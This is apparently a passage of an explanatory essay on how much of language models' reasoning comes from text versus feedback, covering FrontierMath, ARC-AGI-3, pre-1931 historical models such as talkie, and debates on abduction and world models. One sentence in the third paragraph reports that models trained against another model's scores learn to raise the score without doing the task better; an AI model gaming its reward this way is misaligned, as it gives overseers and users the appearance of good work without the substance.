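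Much of the ability to reason about mathematics seems to come from pretraining on text. Base models occasionally write correct solutions to hard problems, and a little further training makes them do so much more often. But the text alone didn't make them reliable. Finished proofs can teach a model many valid steps, but they contain few of the bad ideas the writer rejected, so the model gets little practice telling promising steps from useless ones. It gets that practice from having its own attempts checked.

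Feedback couldn't have replaced the text, at least with this kind of training. AlphaGo Zero could learn Go without human games because even two players moving at random will produce a winner, which gives the program something to learn from. But an untrained language model's chance of hitting on a right answer is about one in a googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰), Byrnes told Liron. At those odds, 5.3 million attempts would almost certainly all fail and produce no reward.

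Feedback is also much easier to provide for some kinds of thinking than for others. DeepSeek says it is hard to build a reliable automatic check for tasks such as writing. When another model gives the score instead, a model trained for long enough tends to learn ways of raising the score without doing the task better. For such tasks, DeepSeek went back to human-written examples and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A historian also tries out explanations and drops most of them before writing an essay, but no program can mark the essay right or wrong the way it can mark an AIME answer.

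## What current frontier systems show about learning from text

A program can also grade answers to FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that can each take a specialist days or weeks. When Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated. Both figures come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

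The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Astra was tested on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch released this set in June 2026 as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if errors had made 42% of the original set unsolvable, a model as good as Astra would have scored about 57% on it, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

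The result shows that a system built around a language model can do such mathematics. It is much less clear what the result shows about learning from text, because human writing was probably only one part of Astra's training, as with other current products, and Astra can also compute for a long time before it answers. OpenAI keeps the details of the training secret. A more informative test would give Astra's base model a few hundred attempts at each problem, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but only OpenAI could run it.

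### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the controls and the goal of a simple video game without instructions, a process that people seldom write down. People can solve all of the games. The best frontier model scored 0.50% in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April. The foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% for Astra.

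The supply of human writing hardly changed between March and September, so additional text probably doesn't explain the rise. Practice on interactive tasks is a more likely cause, though the companies haven't published enough to confirm that.

Astra's 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. On the same day Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of the game in the model's input. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. The gap between the two is informative in another way, because the network had read the same text in both cases. What differed was how the system handled its memory of earlier moves. (OpenAI may also have trained Astra to use these features, so training could still have played a part.)

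Within a game, a model can learn from its own actions by reading the record of them. It doesn't normally keep what it learned, because developers freeze the weights when training ends. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* raises the possibility that such models don't learn in the sense that animals do. A new employee who works out how the office handles refunds still knows it next month, but a model has to look it up in its notes, if it was given a way to keep them. This weakness seems to come from how developers design and train the system, since more text wouldn't unfreeze the weights.

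### Skills that people can't put into words

In the 1970s, AI researchers interviewed doctors about how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. As Transformer points out, the resulting program lacked any expertise that the doctors couldn't express. A language model learns from vastly more text, but that text also leaves out expertise that people can't express.

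AP quotes Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, on what picking up a coffee mug involves, including the shape of things, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. People adjust their walk to a sore knee without thinking about it, he says, so they have little reason to describe how. Here the problem does seem to lie in the text, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that models matched people least well on properties related to action. Pictures would supply only part of what is missing, because a photograph of a mug doesn't record how hard to grip it.

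Driving is a less clear case. A writer for Transformer qualified for a driving test in Florida after 50 hours of supervised driving, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, since a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo drives mostly to carry passengers, not because its system needs the practice.

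Still, if machines need far more experience than people do, text can't be the whole reason, because Waymo's system learns to drive from driving. A tendency to learn slowly from each example would have to come from the network's design or its training, as Branwen conjectured about networks and brains. Transformer also reports that frontier models are often unreliable on long tasks with many steps. Some researchers blame a poor grasp of cause and effect, but accumulated errors or a poor record of earlier steps would produce the same symptom.

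### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

A cleaner test of what a model can learn from text is to train it only on writing from before a certain date. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. Today's models can't take this test because their training data includes the theory.

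Several groups now train such models from scratch. The best known is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe as having 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. (Radford is the researcher whose network learned to recognise the mood of reviews.) The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, introduced TypewriterLM, with 7.2 billion parameters and a collection of 54 billion tokens, nearly all from digitised books in Harvard's library. They also compared it with other historical models and two modern ones:

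| Model | Text up to | Parameters | School science questions | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | not tested |
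| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | not tested |

The science questions are multiple choice, so guessing scores about 25%. For the last column, a model had to give the right year of an event from before its own cut-off and add something that the question hadn't mentioned. Even talkie managed this for only about a third of the events. (The recall figures for the three largest historical models come from versions tuned to answer questions.)

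These models are weak, partly because of the quality of the scanned text. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. The researchers also built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and computing but trained on modern web text. The twin did better overall, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

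Some of the remaining gap may come from style. Luo and colleagues took a common-sense test, kept only the questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite them in older prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. On the rewritten questions, talkie scored 52.3%, almost level with Qwen. A model's apparent common sense depends a good deal on whether the question is written in the kind of English it learned from.

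Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is hard. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the larger version has learned of the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to volumes of long-running publications that the library had catalogued under the year the series began. Such leaks affected under 1% of the later events they asked about, but one leaked physics article could spoil Hassabis's test.

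Post-training can also introduce modern influences into a model trained on old text. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse using examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used Claude to judge its answers, and an earlier version ended up answering in bulleted lists like those in modern web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, taking answers from old documents and rejecting any that used a word missing from the source passage, apart from a short list of exempt words like "the".

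*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. On generated answers, the modern Kimi K3 missed the intended date by an average of 6.6 years, compared with 12.6 for the conversational version of talkie, though talkie scored higher for human authenticity. Kimi can evidently write like someone from the past, but asking it to pretend would not show that it could discover Einstein's equations, because it has already seen them in training.

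### Looking for ideas later than the text

Programming is one test of whether a model can go beyond its text, because nobody had written a program for a digital computer by 1930. Levine and colleagues gave their historical models a few short Python functions as examples and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than their modern counterparts but improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

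In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copies an example and changes one plausible symbol will also get this right occasionally, and talkie had 100 attempts.

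In a project called Machina Mirabilis, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at ideas from modern physics. He described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible physics prose that didn't connect the observations. This description comes from a Chinese newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, which summarises an account in *Nature*.

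The one near miss may reflect training on data from after 1900. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a version of Hla's model, the project's standard base model includes some of this later data, but the Pre-1900 Only version leaves it out.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that looked for an older discovery, the sun-centred system. The researchers trained a model with only 110 million parameters on general text and then on astronomy that puts the Earth at the centre. Phrases about a moving Earth appeared both before and after the astronomy training. The researchers don't claim that the model could reason its way to a sun-centred system, and stray phrases are no evidence that it could.

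None of these failures shows that a model trained on text can't go beyond what the text contains, because the models are too weak for the test. Nobody expects even Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than talkie but trained on about 58 times as many tokens, to found a new branch of physics. A fairer test would first check whether the model can follow the argument for a discovery physicists had already made by the cut-off, when that argument is explained to it. If it can't, its failure to invent the next theory is uninformative. The modern twin would also help, because it shows how well a network of that size handles relativity after reading about it.

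Larger models should eventually make the test more meaningful. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and they estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to reach the level of the original ChatGPT. *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026) still lists the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of this kind. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the work beyond English by training a model on Classical Chinese. But the supply of historical text is fixed, and even the planned models would be far less capable than Astra.

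### Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that larger models of this kind would fail as well. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case. For example, if kettles need power to heat up and a kettle is unplugged, it will stay cold. Induction infers the rule from many cases, such as unplugged kettles that stayed cold. Abduction starts from a surprising result, such as a cold kettle, and proposes a possible explanation.

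Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, and that one could plausibly work out general relativity if given Einstein's starting assumptions. According to The Decoder, he also accepts that they can do ordinary abduction, such as a doctor picking the most likely disease from a known list. But he denies that they can invent a cause that no existing language describes.

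Zahavy's case study is general relativity. Newton's theory fitted every known measurement except a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein therefore had too little data to arrive at his theory by induction. He couldn't deduce its axioms either, because axioms are where deduction starts. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached them by simulating physical situations in his mind, and that a model would need similar simulations, grounded in the senses and consistent with physics.

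The argument about scarce data shows that fitting curves to measurements wouldn't have been enough. But Einstein also had a great deal to read, including Maxwell's equations, Mach's criticisms of Newton and reports of experiments on the speed of light. One example of how a person made the jump isn't enough to support Zahavy's further claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. Making such a jump is also a standard that almost no human thinker meets.

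A later result in mathematics is harder for Zahavy to explain. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Science and Technology Daily, Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the orbit experiment, calls this real conceptual progress. He says the AI introduced some new abstractions on a small scale and didn't simply search by brute force. But he also says it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he doesn't put it on a level with Einstein. Zahavy can reasonably reply that a mathematical proof isn't a new theory of nature. However, his prediction becomes hard to test if each success counts as recombination once people understand it.

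### Experience, scaling and exploration

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI systems have learned nearly all they can from human data in mathematics, coding and science, and will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They suggest that a model that learned to reason from the writing of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, while one that learned from the writing of 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these stages by running experiments, which a system that only copies their thoughts can't do.

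Since then, feedback has become more important in much the way they expected. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error. The success of frontier systems on FrontierMath is at least consistent with the same method. But those systems still begin with human text, and most don't keep learning from a continuous stream of experience, which was the larger part of the prediction.

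Ilya Sutskever once argued that predicting text means learning the processes behind it. Transformer reports that by late 2025 he was calling 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and saying that the field was returning to research. He expected existing methods to keep improving for a while and then level off, and he thought that models generalise much worse than people. Scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 don't yet show this levelling off. His claim about generalising is harder to judge, because a high score doesn't show how much practice the model needed to reach it.

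The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing, technologies that pass on what people have already found out. She thinks children do something different when they explore. In a 2023 study by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, people and language models had to choose a ruler, a stove or a round-bottomed teapot to draw a circle without a compass. Children and adults chose the teapot more often than the language models of the time, which tended to choose the ruler, the object usually associated with a compass. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) still argues that children and AI differ.

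ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to her idea of exploration than most tests do, and the rise in scores from 0.50% to 62.7% counts against a general claim that AI systems can't explore. It doesn't refute the claim about imitation, because nobody has shown that a model can get this ability from text alone. Children also choose what to find out, whereas somebody gave Astra the games to play.

The other side expects models to keep improving as developers scale them up, as Branwen did in 2020. According to Transformer, little hard evidence suggests that scaling will soon stop working. The prediction of continued improvement has matched benchmark scores best, but the meaning of "scaling" has changed. Branwen's argument was about larger networks predicting more text, while companies now also scale up reinforcement learning and the computing that a model uses to answer. The record supports the view that investing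 more in this mixture improves models, but it doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

### Companies founded on the alternatives

Several of these researchers have started companies. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. LeCun started AMI Labs to build world models, by which he means systems that let an AI predict the consequences of its actions. His preferred design compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting every word or pixel. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of this type, could move particular objects on command without having seen them before.

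Companies use "world model" to mean different things. In an essay described by AP, World Labs founder Fei-Fei Li distinguishes three kinds. Renderers make scenes that look right but aren't reliable for teaching robots much. Simulators reproduce a place's physical structure accurately enough to train robots in, and planners work out what a robot should do next. Overworld, a small company in Rhode Island, builds game worlds that change as the player moves through them. Its founder, Louis Castricato, left a doctorate on language models in its eighth year because he thought the fundamental research was finished.

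So far these ventures are better evidence of what investors and researchers believe than of what text lacks. The robot with V-JEPA 2 shows that a system can learn something useful from video and action, but to find out whether text lacks it, researchers would have to compare that system with a language model given the same robot and practice. The frontier companies may make that comparison harder. DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world, so a future system that can pick up a mug may well have learned from books, video and a robot's mistakes together.
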